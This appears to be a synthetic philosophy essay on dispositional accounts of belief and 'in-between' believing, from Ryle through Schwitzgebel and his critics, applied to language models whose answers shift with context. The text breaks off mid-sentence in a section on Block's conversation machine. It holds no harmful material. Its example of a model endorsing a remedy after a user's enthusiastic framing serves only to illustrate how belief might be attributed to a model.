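# Dispositional accounts of belief and in-between believing applied to language models

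## What it means to call belief a disposition

On a dispositional account of belief, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, reason and act in certain ways. A woman who believes that her train leaves at six need not be thinking about the train. She would answer "six" if asked, she would start to hurry at a quarter to six, and she would be surprised to see the train leave at half past five. On a dispositional account, her belief consists in facts like these. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the best-known early statement of the approach. Ryle was writing about people, but philosophers have recently begun to apply the approach to large language models.

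Language models are a difficult case for attributing belief because their assertions can depend heavily on how someone asks. Suppose a user asks a model whether a herbal remedy prevents colds, and the model says that it does not. A second user asks the same question after mentioning that the remedy has kept her family healthy for years, and the model says that it does. It is then unclear what, if anything, the model believes about the remedy. If a person gave both answers within an hour, we might suspect that he was humoring one of his listeners or had never had a settled view. To choose between those explanations, we need some idea of what it is to have the belief. The dispositional account supplies one that does not start with what is inside the head or the machine.

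### Dispositions and conditionals

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions. Ryle introduces the idea with brittle glass and soluble sugar. A glass can be brittle although nothing ever breaks it, because its brittleness is a matter of what would happen if something struck it. The simplest way to make this exact is the simple conditional analysis, which runs, slightly reworded from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006):

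*x* is disposed to do *M* in *C* if and only if *x* would do *M* were *C* to occur.

*C* is the stimulus condition (a blow) and *M* is the manifestation (breaking). Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the analysis in some form.

The word "would" matters in this analysis because the ordinary "if" of formal logic makes "if A, then B" true whenever A is false. On that reading, "if this goes into water, it dissolves" is true of any stone that never gets wet, so every such stone counts as soluble. Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define dispositions with the logical "if" in the 1920s and 1930s, avoided this problem by restricting his rule to things that had actually been put in water, which left undefined whether anything else is soluble. A conditional with "would" also covers things that are never put in water, since it concerns what would happen if they were. The analysis has well-known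 counterexamples, such as a fragile glass that would survive a blow because it is in thick packing, but it is good enough to show what dispositional theorists of belief have in mind.

Another difficulty bears more directly on belief. The word "fragile" does not specify a stimulus or a manifestation. Striking presumably counts as a stimulus, but it is unclear whether twisting or shaking does. Shattering counts as a manifestation, and perhaps the collapse of a house of cards does too. Philosophers therefore distinguish conventional dispositions, such as fragility, from canonical ones, such as the disposition to break when struck, whose descriptions specify both the stimulus and the manifestation. The simple conditional analysis applies only to canonical dispositions. "Believes that the ice is thin" is far from canonical, so a dispositional theorist of belief has to explain which conditionals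 go with it.

### Ryle on thin ice

Ryle rejected a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes, in which verbs like "believe" and "hope" describe episodes in a private stream of consciousness that only its owner can observe. He objected that a teacher or a friend could then never be sure what anyone else believed, whereas people make such judgments every day, mostly get them right, and know how to correct them. He thought that philosophers had been looking for the wrong type of thing, like a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is, not realizing that the University is the way those places are organized.

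Ryle's fullest example of belief is a man who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. The man tells himself and others so without hesitation, agrees when someone else says it, objects when someone denies it, and draws consequences from it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder, dwell on possible disasters and warn other skaters. Ryle gives assertion no special authority over the other dispositions. They all "hang together on a common propositional hook", in his phrase, because a description of any of them, even the shudder, would have to mention thin ice.

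For Ryle, belief is a disposition that shows itself in many different ways, like most of the dispositions that interest him. He calls the habit of smoking a pipe a single-track disposition because it shows itself in nearly the same way every time. A hard object, by contrast, resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who bumps into it. Similarly, to convey the particular pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to show her acting, speaking and feeling in many situations, because no single reaction would have captured it.

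This is the basis of Ryle's case against treating belief as an inner event. A philosopher who expects every disposition to have one characteristic exercise will suppose that a man who believes the earth is round must, from time to time, inwardly affirm "the earth is round" with a feeling of confidence. Ryle argues that this affirmation is neither sufficient nor necessary for the belief. Even if we knew the man made it, we would not accept that he believed the earth is round unless he also inferred, imagined, said and did many other fitting things. If he did those other things, we would credit him with the belief even if we had excellent reason to think he never made the affirmation.

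The argument relies on our ordinary standards for crediting people with beliefs. An opponent can accept Ryle's account of those standards and still hold that conduct is only evidence for belief, as a fever is evidence for an infection. Ryle also argues against this view. He writes that statements about dispositions "narrate no incidents" and work like tickets that entitle the holder to infer one thing from another. Someone who knows that John Doe knows French may infer, from his having read a telegram in French, that he understood it. A philosopher who insists that this inference needs a hidden process to support it will then need another hidden process to support his own inference to the first, and so on without end. This regress counts against the idea that dispositional statements are disguised reports of hidden events. Scientists can still look for whatever in the brain explains the disposition,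 as they might look for what in the structure of glass explains its brittleness.

Two minor points in Ryle help describe inconsistent speakers. First, he classes "know" as a capacity verb, since to know is to be equipped to get something right, and "believe" as a tendency verb. To attribute a tendency is, roughly, to say that something is a good bet, which allows for exceptions. This also explains why we can call a belief wavering or intermittent, though these words sound wrong for knowledge. Second, we still say that a man knows French even if he fails to respond to it when he is asleep, drunk or in a panic. "Knows French" is vague about how much failure it allows, but Ryle considers it no less useful for being vague.

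Ryle describes a skater whose dispositions conflict. The man insists, to others and to himself, that the ice will hold, but he keeps to the edge, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the life-belts. Ryle concludes that the man has qualms, but leaves open whether he believes the ice will hold. Eric Schwitzgebel later described cases like this as in between believing and not believing.

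### Marcus and Stalnaker

In 1990, the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus condensed Ryle's open list into a single definition: a person believes that something is so if and only if, given her desires, needs and external circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were so. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, explains that she was reacting against many philosophers' view of belief as inward assent to a sentence. That view leaves out dogs and infants, who have beliefs and make choices without any language. Marcus argued that beliefs are supposed to guide action in general, and that speech is only one part of action.

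It follows that sincere assent does not settle what a person believes, even if that person fully understands the words. The dispositional account also changes what counts as irrational. A woman who says she loves her partner but treats her partner badly may have made no logical mistake. She is irrational because her conduct does not fit her words, and Marcus took rationality in general to be behavioral coherence of this kind. Richard sees some merit in the idea that behavioral dispositions explain belief, but thinks it is a mistake simply to define belief in terms of them.

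Marcus had to mention desires because people with the same belief can act in opposite ways. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will stay off it if she wants to live, but walk out onto it if she wants to drown. Robert Stalnaker, in 1984, defined belief and desire in terms of each other. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025), he says that a person believes that P if she is disposed to do what would generally get her what she wants, supposing that P and her other beliefs were true. She desires that P if she is disposed to do what would generally make P come about, supposing that her beliefs were true. On this account, we can't infer either a person's beliefs or her desires from her conduct without taking the other into account.

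Different pairs of belief and desire can explain the same action. A skater who goes around the middle of a pond may think the ice there is thin and want to stay dry, or think it is thick and want to avoid the crowd. If he then warns a stranger away from the middle, the second explanation becomes less plausible, though it could still be right if he also enjoys practical jokes. Observing more of his behavior in more varied situations narrows the range of plausible pairs, so a dispositionalist looks at the whole pattern before attributing any single belief.

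Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini classify Marcus and Stalnaker as narrow dispositionalists because their definitions of belief don't include dispositions to have conscious experiences. Ryle is harder to place. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite him in connection with behaviorism, the view that only dispositions to behave matter, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) says he is arguably a liberal dispositionalist, one who also counts private thoughts and feelings. His own text supports the second reading, since he describes a man who believes that the ice is thin as prone to imagine disasters and have certain feelings, as well as to skate with care.

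The main rival to all of these views is representationalism, which holds that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role, for instance by being available for inference and planning. Schwitzgebel, himself a dispositionalist, calls it probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy (*The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, 2022).

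An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement between dispositionalists and representationalists. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. His behavior, actual and potential, is perfectly normal by human standards, but nobody has any idea what goes on inside his head. A dispositionalist will already grant that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist may take his behavior as strong evidence that he has the internal representations belief requires. The line between the views is not always sharp. The encyclopedia names Stalnaker among the philosophers who seem to combine representationalism with functionalism, the view that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the state it is. One can think that representations produce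 the pattern of behavior and still hold that the pattern is what makes a state a belief.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is, in mathematical terms, a function from a text to probabilities. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole continuation. If *x* is the text so far and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are the tokens of a possible answer, then

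p(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) · p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to every text short enough for it to process. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, and in ordinary use they stay fixed during a conversation.

A program generates an answer by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The same question can therefore receive different answers. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, the answer will be "no" in about one run in ten.

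A model's context is the text it receives. In a chatbot, this usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company or developer that the user often does not see. After that, it includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any supplied documents. Changing the context changes the probability of each answer, so its effect differs from an unlucky draw. When the user praised the remedy in her opening remark, she may have made agreement the likely answer rather than the one answer in ten.

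Developers can also change the weights through further training, called fine-tuning, for example by giving the model sample answers to learn from or by rewarding the responses they prefer. A system prompt affects only the conversations that include it, whereas fine-tuning can shift the model's responses in every context, including ones the developers never considered.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so it can change the answer, but it isn't necessarily a complete record of the computation behind that answer. With tool use, a surrounding program carries out some of the model's output as commands and adds the results to the context. The model can then search the web, run code or send an email, so its output has effects that don't depend on a reader.

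The simple conditional analysis fits a system of this kind rather well if "would do *M*" is changed to "would do *M* with high probability", which is close to Ryle's good bet. The system is also unusually easy to test, because a researcher can restore exactly the same context and run the model a thousand times. A person who is asked a question twice remembers the first time, and this may affect her second answer.

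Suppose that such a test puts the probability of endorsing the remedy at 0.05 after the plain question and 0.8 after the enthusiastic one. The model is then disposed in the first context to deny that the remedy works, and in the second to assert that it does. The same weights have both dispositions at once without contradiction, just as a glass can survive a tap and break under a hammer. Both are canonical dispositions, which means that their descriptions specify the conditions in which they show. Because "believes that the remedy works" doesn't specify any conditions, someone applying it has to decide whether a believer's answer should hold steady after the enthusiastic opening, or whether the opening is more like the drink and panic that excuse a man who knows French for failing to speak it.

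## Liberal dispositionalism and in-between believing

Ryle listed many things that a man who believes the ice is thin tends to do and feel, but he did not explain how many of these tendencies a believer needs or which lapses count against him. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has worked on both questions since 2001. His account allows a third answer besides "she believes it" and "she doesn't", so it suits people whose words and conduct conflict.

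### Matching a stereotype

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) starts from the idea of a stereotype, a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with a thing. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs. A white or three-legged tiger is still a tiger, though not a typical one. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions. The one for being hot-tempered includes getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting that stereotype. Schwitzgebel thinks belief works in much the same way, so that to believe that P is to match the dispositional stereotype for believing that P "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects".

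His usual example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the dispositions in its stereotype are behavioral, such as saying that there is beer when asked, or going to the fridge for one. Others are cognitive, such as the tendency to conclude that there is beer in the house. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised (and not just looking surprised) when the fridge turns out to be empty. Many dispositions mix the three, such as the tendency to search the fridge anxiously for the last bottle.

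In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), Schwitzgebel calls an account of this type liberal because it gives all of these dispositions equal weight, whereas intellectualist accounts give priority to what a person would sincerely endorse. Including experience helps with some old counterexamples, such as Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", creatures with beliefs and desires about the weather who are constitutionally unable to act on them. An account based only on behavior has no basis for attributing these beliefs, but Schwitzgebel can point to what the weather watchers feel and infer. On his account, a being without conscious experience can never match the whole stereotype, and he uses a separate term, belief*, for the pattern without that requirement.

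Schwitzgebel asks when we can correctly say that a particular person believes a particular thing. He does not try to translate talk about belief into other terms. Stalnaker defined belief and desire together, whereas Schwitzgebel mentions other beliefs and desires whenever he needs them. Mentioning them would be circular if he were trying to explain what belief is to someone who had no notion of the mental.

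No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Even a feeling of inward assent isn't enough, since a person can feel it toward a sentence she does not really understand. As a rough guide, the more of the dispositions someone has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more apt it is to say that she has the belief. How much is enough depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who reads and remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but has no idea whether they were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to know how she will do on a quiz about dates, we can say that she believes it. If we want to know whether she has grasped that Europeans landed there, we would hesitate to say so. The best short description of her state of mind differs between the two cases, although she is in the same state in both.

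### All else being equal

Joe knows there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and tells his thirsty guest that he has none. Nobody would conclude that Joe has lost his belief. The dispositions in a stereotype hold only if all else is equal, and it isn't here because Joe has decided to lie. Schwitzgebel says that such a lapse is excused and does not count against the belief at all. He would also excuse Joe if he kept quiet because he had blacked out, didn't understand the guest's language, or knew that his voice would set off a bomb.

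Suppose instead that Joe denies having beer, and he is not lying, has not misunderstood and is under no outside pressure. Nothing then excuses his denial, so the natural conclusion is that he does not realize the beer is there. Other conditions, such as distraction, poor reasoning and ignorance of related facts, are only partial excuses. If Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but does not think Budweiser is a kind of beer, it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge.

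Schwitzgebel's account has no rule that separates excuses from real failures. We have to judge how wide the range of circumstances is in which the pattern fails, and how much we care about those circumstances. Schwitzgebel considers the idea that an excused lapse stays within a narrow range of circumstances, as when stingy Joe goes back to behaving like any other owner of beer once the guest leaves. He decides that this is true but adds little, because it only spells out what "all else being equal" means in any generalization. For example, traffic in Los Angeles slows down at five on weekdays unless it is a holiday, there is a freak snowstorm, or any of countless other things happens, and no one can write out the full list.

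This makes the account rather permissive. Schwitzgebel accepts that a man may be disposed to interpret his colleagues' remarks charitably even if he usually fails to do so, as long as sleep or a foul mood excuses each failure. With enough excuses, one could defend any attribution. But anyone who offers an excuse also predicts that the usual pattern will return when the excusing condition goes away, and we can check whether it does. So whether the enthusiastic user's opening remark excuses the model's endorsement of her herbal remedy depends partly on how many other openings would have the same effect and how common they are.

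Sometimes we cannot tell whether a disposition is blocked or missing. Tumulty (2012), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, describes two ways of making sense of a person who doesn't act as we expect. We may find that something is inhibiting a disposition she has, as when she doesn't mention a surprise party to the friend it is for. Or we may find out why she lacks the disposition. When there is no clear difference between the two cases, Tumulty treats it as indeterminate whether the person has the belief.

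### Three people in between

In 2001, Schwitzgebel argued that belief often works like extraversion, which few people show in every respect. A woman may love parties, hate meeting strangers, and talk a great deal at work but very little at home. No one insists that she must "really" be an extravert or an introvert. Once we know how she behaves in each situation, we know all we want to know. Schwitzgebel gave three examples of beliefs like this, which Rowbottom (2007) retells and criticizes in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*.

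The first concerns Konstantin, who lived across the hall from Schwitzgebel in his first year at college. At the time, Schwitzgebel fully believed that Konstantin had a certain surname, and he expects to have forgotten the man entirely by eighty. In between, whether he remembers depends on the situation. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* describes a similar case in more detail. The ability to recall a name goes first, while he can still pick it out from similar ones, and then recognition gradually becomes less reliable. So in the middle years he can agree when someone mentions the name and reject a wrong one, but he can't produce it when asked or use it to look the man up. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be odd if the belief disappeared at one particular moment.

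Roshini teaches fourth grade. When she lists the low prime numbers for her class, she always gets them right and leaves out 1. But she sometimes gives a definition of "prime" that fails to exclude 1, and she would usually agree with that definition if someone else gave it. If pressed, she would correct it. So she is disposed to assert the definition and accept it from others, but not to apply it to 1 or keep defending it when someone raises the problem.

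During a church service, or when a child is born or a friend dies, Antonio feels certain that a divine force is at work in the world. In other settings, he feels just as strongly that there is no such thing. He has the dispositions to feel like a believer and like an unbeliever at the same time, because each is a matter of how he would react if the occasion arose.

Schwitzgebel added a fourth person, Geraldine, in 2002 to illustrate this last point. Her teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her friends and her husband, yet she sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit to her therapist that he smokes. Saying that her belief switches back and forth doesn't settle what she believes while she is working on a client's account and not thinking about her son. Schwitzgebel answers that she neither quite believes nor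 quite fails to believe that he smokes. Even if we knew all her dispositions, there would be no further fact about what she believes "underneath it all".

On this view, someone in an in-between state does not hold two contradictory beliefs. Geraldine could not fully believe both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, because that would require incompatible patterns of disposition, as would being both a thorough extravert and a thorough introvert.

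### Why being in between is not a credence of 0.5

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Partly believing a proposition is different from having a middling credence in it. The philosopher H. H. Price drew a similar distinction in *Half-Belief* (Price 1964), where he contrasted a man who thinks, without being sure, that a letter will come tomorrow with a man who is religious only on Sundays. The first man's mild confidence stays the same all day unless he gets new evidence, such as news that his correspondent has influenza. The second man prays, feels contrite and inwardly assents in church, perhaps with great conviction, but hardly ever thinks to forgive anyone during the week. Price called the second attitude half-belief, and said that people throw it off when circumstances change even though the evidence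 has not. For example, a man who always steps around ladders will walk straight under one if he is about to miss a train.

In-between believing and having an intermediate credence affect conduct differently. Suppose Marta has a steady credence of 0.5 that the ferry to a nearby island runs on Mondays. She tells anyone who asks that it might run, and she would pay up to 50 cents for a betting slip worth $1 if it does. Tom is in between. At home with his family, he is confident that the ferry runs and would pay up to 95 cents for the slip. At the office, he is equally confident that it doesn't and would sell the slip for 5 cents. He learns nothing about the timetable in either place. If he spends half his time in each, his average credence is 0.5, the same as Marta's.

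Now suppose that a mistake in either direction, a wasted trip to the harbor or a missed day on the island, would cost either of them $100, while phoning the ferry company costs $10 in time and trouble. A person with credence *c* who skips the call and acts on the likelier possibility has an expected loss, in dollars, of

100 × min(*c*, 1 − *c*).

For Marta this is $50, so she phones. For Tom it is $5 at home and $5 at the office, so he doesn't phone from either place. He packs a picnic for Monday when he is at home and schedules a Monday meeting when he is at work. Anyone who predicted his behavior from his average credence would wrongly expect him to phone. A trader could also sell him the slip at home for 95 cents and buy it back at the office for 5 cents, leaving him 90 cents poorer whether or not the ferry runs. This wouldn't work on Marta, because she won't buy the slip for more than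 50 cents or sell it for less.

Someone with a middling credence also matches the stereotype only in part, since she hesitates to assert p and isn't very surprised if it turns out false. Schwitzgebel therefore counts low confidence among the ways people depart from a belief stereotype, along with gradual forgetting, self-deception, and skills that a person cannot put into words. In that broad sense, Marta is in between as well. But his main examples are people like Tom, who are confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others. He also rejects the idea that any credence above 0.5 amounts to belief. He thinks that saying a person with a credence of 0.55 simply believes p is as artificial as calling a color yellow because it is 55 percent yellow, 25 percent blue and 20 percent red.

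### Rowbottom's defense of degrees of belief

Rowbottom has no objection in principle to in-between states. He argues that the 2001 examples don't show that such states exist, and that degrees of belief could account for them if they do.

Rowbottom objects to the example of Konstantin by pointing out that even during that first year at college, Schwitzgebel would have failed to remember the name in some conditions, for instance if he had been blind drunk or had taken LSD. If failing to remember in some contexts puts a person in between, then nobody fully believes anything. The clause about all else being equal answers this objection, because it excuses failures caused by drunkenness but not those caused by forty years of fading memory. Rowbottom also suggests that the memory itself might remain in full while access to it is lost in an instant, and that the belief ends at that instant. This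 gives belief a sharp boundary, but a strange one, because an old man who could recover the name only by hearing one particular song would count as believing it until the song stopped reminding him.

His argument is stronger in Roshini's case. He thinks that she has inconsistent beliefs, as even brilliant people sometimes do, and that once she notices the conflict she will have to change either her definition or her list. Schwitzgebel can reply that she doesn't fully believe the definition because she fails to draw an obvious consequence from it. But everyone misses some consequences of what they believe, and missing this one does not seem serious enough to rule out the ordinary description, that she has two conflicting beliefs. A similar example from 2002 is harder to describe this way. Ellen sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet when she speaks Spanish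 she correctly uses words like "anarquista" as masculine for a male anarchist. Her belief conflicts with a habit of speech, and she would not state the rule behind the habit unless one of those words came to mind.

Rowbottom objects that the third example relies on Antonio's feelings. Frank Ramsey observed in 1926 that people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of, and he proposed measuring degrees of belief by betting instead. So Antonio's rapture in church may be weak evidence of his credence. Rowbottom suggests repairing the example by supposing that the bets Antonio would take on God's existence also change with his mood. The example then seems sound.

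His main argument is that credences can vary with context without any trouble. Write D(p, B) for a person's degree of belief in p given background information B. Then nothing stops someone from having

D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1,

so that she is certain of opposite things in two situations because she has different information in them. This is correct, but it does not cover Tom, or Antonio after the repair, since neither of them gains or loses relevant information when he moves from one setting to the other. Rowbottom sees the gap. For such cases he suggests that being in between may just consist in having a credence at each moment that is highly sensitive to context. He adds that he isn't defending Bayesianism, the theory of how credences ought to change with evidence, which he rejects.

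His suggestion is good, and it comes close to the view he is criticizing. Let *c*(*s*) be a person's credence in p in setting *s*. Marta's function is flat at 0.5, while Tom's is 0.95 at home and 0.05 at the office. While Tom is at home, he differs from someone who is steadily confident that the ferry runs only in how he would bet at the office, which is a fact about his dispositions. Rowbottom has shown that credences can help to describe in-between believers, but not that a single credence describes them, which is the claim Schwitzgebel denied.

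Even a separate credence for each setting may leave something out, because a person's responses can diverge within one setting. Schwitzgebel mentions a driver who knows exactly when and how far to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but couldn't tell anyone. During the years when Schwitzgebel is forgetting Konstantin's name, he may be sure of it when he sees it written down but unable to recall it when asked. To capture this, the credences would have to depend on the question and the type of response as well as the setting, which would make them a dispositional profile in numerical form.

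Rowbottom also raises an objection using a variant of Ryle's skater. The man tells himself the ice is thin, skates warily and shudders, but never tells anyone else. Most likely, he is a nasty prankster who hopes to see someone fall in, so there seems to be a fact about what he believes despite his mixed dispositions. But the prankster's wish to conceal his belief excuses his silence, just as Joe's stinginess excuses his, and Rowbottom concedes that the 2002 paper deals with such cases.

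His other complaint is stronger. Schwitzgebel speaks of the "proportion" of stereotypical dispositions that a person has, but he also holds that the list of them is endless, and it is hard to see what a proportion of an endless list could be. Even if the list were finite, the proportion would depend on how we count, since offering beer to guests could be one disposition or a separate one for each guest. Schwitzgebel only meant the wording as a rough guide, and his account still works if he drops it and leaves the matter to judgment. But then the account gives no basis for saying that Geraldine believes 40 percent of the way that her son smokes, and any numerical score for how well someone matches a belief would depend on what the scorer chose to count.

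### What is wrong with being in between

Schwitzgebel himself has since raised a difficulty for the comparison between beliefs and personality traits. If the two have the same structure, we need to explain why mixed dispositions are irrational in one case but not the other. An in-between extravert can be thrilled by parties on some days and loathe them on others without being irrational. But a man is irrational if, with no excuse or explanation, he acts on some days as though the Earth were the third planet from the Sun and on others as though it were the fourth.

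He replies, in part, that the contrast is less sharp than it looks. A person who longed for company whenever the wall beside her was beige, and shrank from it whenever the wall was white, would also be odd, and would keep accepting invitations she later regretted. And some in-between believers are perfectly rational, including people with a middling credence and people with a skill they can't put into words. He also replies that stable beliefs help us keep track of the world and act on what we have learned, and that someone with fragmented dispositions loses that benefit. He has not decided whether these replies are enough. A reader suggested another explanation, which he liked, that much of what a believer does succeeds only if the belief is true. If I carry an umbrella and also wear a silk shirt that rain would ruin, one of those choices is bound to turn out badly. The same is true of Tom's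 picnic and his Monday meeting. A woman who is outgoing on Tuesdays and shy on Wednesdays has no such problem, unless on a Tuesday she promises to go to a party the next day.

This explains why we criticize Tom and not Marta, and it allows for exceptions. Price thought half-belief could be good when a person is giving up a whole outlook, since many people can't move from one set of convictions to another without half-believing the new one for a while.

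How to classify someone in between is sometimes partly a matter of choice. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, describes Kennedy, who sincerely says that money above a basic income doesn't matter much, but whose decisions and emotional reactions don't fit what she says. An intellectualist would say she believes it because she sincerely endorses it, while a stricter philosopher would say she doesn't because she doesn't live by it. Schwitzgebel thinks the facts allow more than one way of classifying her, and that we should choose based on what we care about in belief, which for him is mainly how people live. He still prefers "in between" to a flat denial, because what she sincerely says is part of how she lives. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* takes the same view of people who sincerely affirm racial equality but act otherwise.

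Tumulty denies that in-between belief is a third state of mind, located between belief and its absence. On her view, the term is only a convenient way of saying that a person doesn't fully fit the stereotype for believing p, or for any neighboring attitude such as believing not-p or imagining p. Similarly, someone who can't quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two" need not be singing some other song.

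Tumulty's main example is the Capgras delusion, in which a person insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. A woman with this delusion may say that her husband has been kidnapped, yet never report it to the police, and calmly share a bed with the supposed impostor. Calling her in between tells us very little unless we also say which of these things she does and doesn't do. Tumulty still sees no harm in a therapist saying, as shorthand, that the woman believes her husband is an impostor, as long as the listener doesn't expect her to call the police.

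## Objections to dispositional theories, and the replies

Most philosophers of mind had rejected dispositional theories of belief long before Schwitzgebel revived them. Some of the standard objections work only against theories that define belief by behavior alone. Others also threaten Schwitzgebel's version, and his critics have recently added objections from psychology.

### Circular definitions

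In 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each pointed out that a belief on its own doesn't dispose anyone to do anything in particular. In Chisholm's example, which Schwitzgebel repeats, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railroad station in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and has some idea of the way. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who once did penance by standing bareheaded in the rain in a market place. Expecting rain disposes someone to wait for it in the open only if, like Johnson, he wants to get wet. A definition of a belief therefore has to mention desires, and a definition of a desire has to mention beliefs, so the definitions are circular.

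David Lewis showed in 1972 how to avoid the circle by defining all the mental terms at once. Take a toy theory with two of them, *b* for the belief that it is raining and *d* for the desire to stay dry. Suppose that common sense tells us three things:

- Standing at a window while it rains tends to put a person in *b*.
- Having caught a chill in the last downpour tends to put a person in *d*.
- A person in both *b* and *d* tends to pick up an umbrella on the way out.

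Call all of this together T(*b*, *d*). Now replace the two names with variables, and define the belief as follows:

S believes that it is raining if and only if ∃*x* ∃*y* (T(*x*, *y*) and S is in *x*).

In words, there are two states related to each other, to rain, and to umbrellas in the ways the theory describes, and S is in the first of them. The right-hand side contains no mental terms. Three generalizations are too few to single out a belief, but Lewis meant T to contain all the common-sense generalizations about the mind.

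Schwitzgebel can accept the circularity, since he never set out to translate talk about belief into other terms. His later paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), goes further and says that Lewis's method could in principle remove all the terms for cognitive states together, leaving only terms for behavior and conscious experience. That would require the full theory T, which nobody has written out. Still, Chisholm's and Geach's point defeats only the attempt to translate beliefs into behavior one at a time.

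### Super-Spartans and perfect actors

In 1963, Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or groan. In a more extreme version, they won't even admit to being in pain. If pain were a disposition to behave in certain ways, they would have none. A similar case for belief is a courtier who believes that the king is a fraud but would never show it, whatever the circumstances. The reverse case is a perfect actor, who would always behave like a loyal subject but doesn't believe what he professes.

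*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* answers that few behaviorists claimed that everyone in a given state of mind behaves in the same obvious way. Most claimed only that being in one state rather than another makes a discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. The courtier might talk freely if she were safely abroad, and the actor might stop bowing if the king fell from power. This is a good reply to any realistic example. It fails if we stipulate that no circumstances would reveal a difference, because a behaviorist then has to say that the courtier believes exactly what a sincere royalist believes.

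Schwitzgebel avoids this conclusion because his account includes what the courtier thinks and feels. He excuses her silence, as he does stingy Joe's. He also considers a person who calls plaid dungarees hideous and refuses to wear them, but who feels a secret delight when she sees a pair, or experiences nothing but the sound of a trumpet. Most of us would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous. But he suspects that a pure case, in which someone always says one thing while inwardly thinking the opposite, is hard even to imagine coherently.

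So Putnam's objection works against behaviorism but not against liberal dispositionalism, which avoids it by making belief depend on consciousness. Someone unwilling to accept that dependence can still accept the odd verdict about the courtier, which matters only in cases where nobody but the courtier herself could ever have evidence of what she thinks.

### Whether a disposition can cause an action

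Geronimo goes to the station because he believes that his aunt is arriving. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that a disposition can't cause him to go. A fragile glass doesn't break until something strikes it, and a disposition to go to the station likewise needs a mental event to trigger it. The dispositionalist might reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. If that is something in the brain, they object, no single kind of brain state corresponds to a given belief, so the cause would be an enormous list of alternatives with nothing in common. If it is something psychological, the obvious candidate is a mental representation, which would concede the point to representationalism. They also reject the reply that beliefs aren't causes, because believing that P, and that if P then Q, seems to cause people to believe that Q.

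Schwitzgebel replies that the word "because" doesn't always introduce a cause of this kind. We say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and that a curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described a type of explanation that may fit belief even better. When a sealed flask of boiling water cracks, particular molecules hit the glass at the place where it gave way. The boiling still explains the crack, because other molecules would have cracked the flask if those hadn't. Similarly, Geronimo's belief about his aunt explains his trip if one inner event or another was bound to send him to the station.

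Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that dispositions can explain things in a looser sense. A man's conscientiousness helps us understand why he has no credit card debt, but they don't regard it as part of the mechanism that makes him pay his bills. They want beliefs to be part of the mechanism that produces action. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel replies that representationalists then have to say exactly which representation produced a given action. If a woman gets up to fetch a beer, was the cause "there is beer in the fridge", "there is beer in the fridge door", or both? He doubts that such questions have answers. Dispositionalists do have to give up the idea that beliefs are parts of the mechanism, but ordinary explanations of what people do can work without it.

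### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could pass for an intelligent person in an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers list in advance every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a message A, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with A and prints the next line, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints the next line, and so on. Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster. It also doesn't seem to believe anything it says.

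Nobody could build it. Even if the judge had only 100 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 50 turns, the list would have to cover
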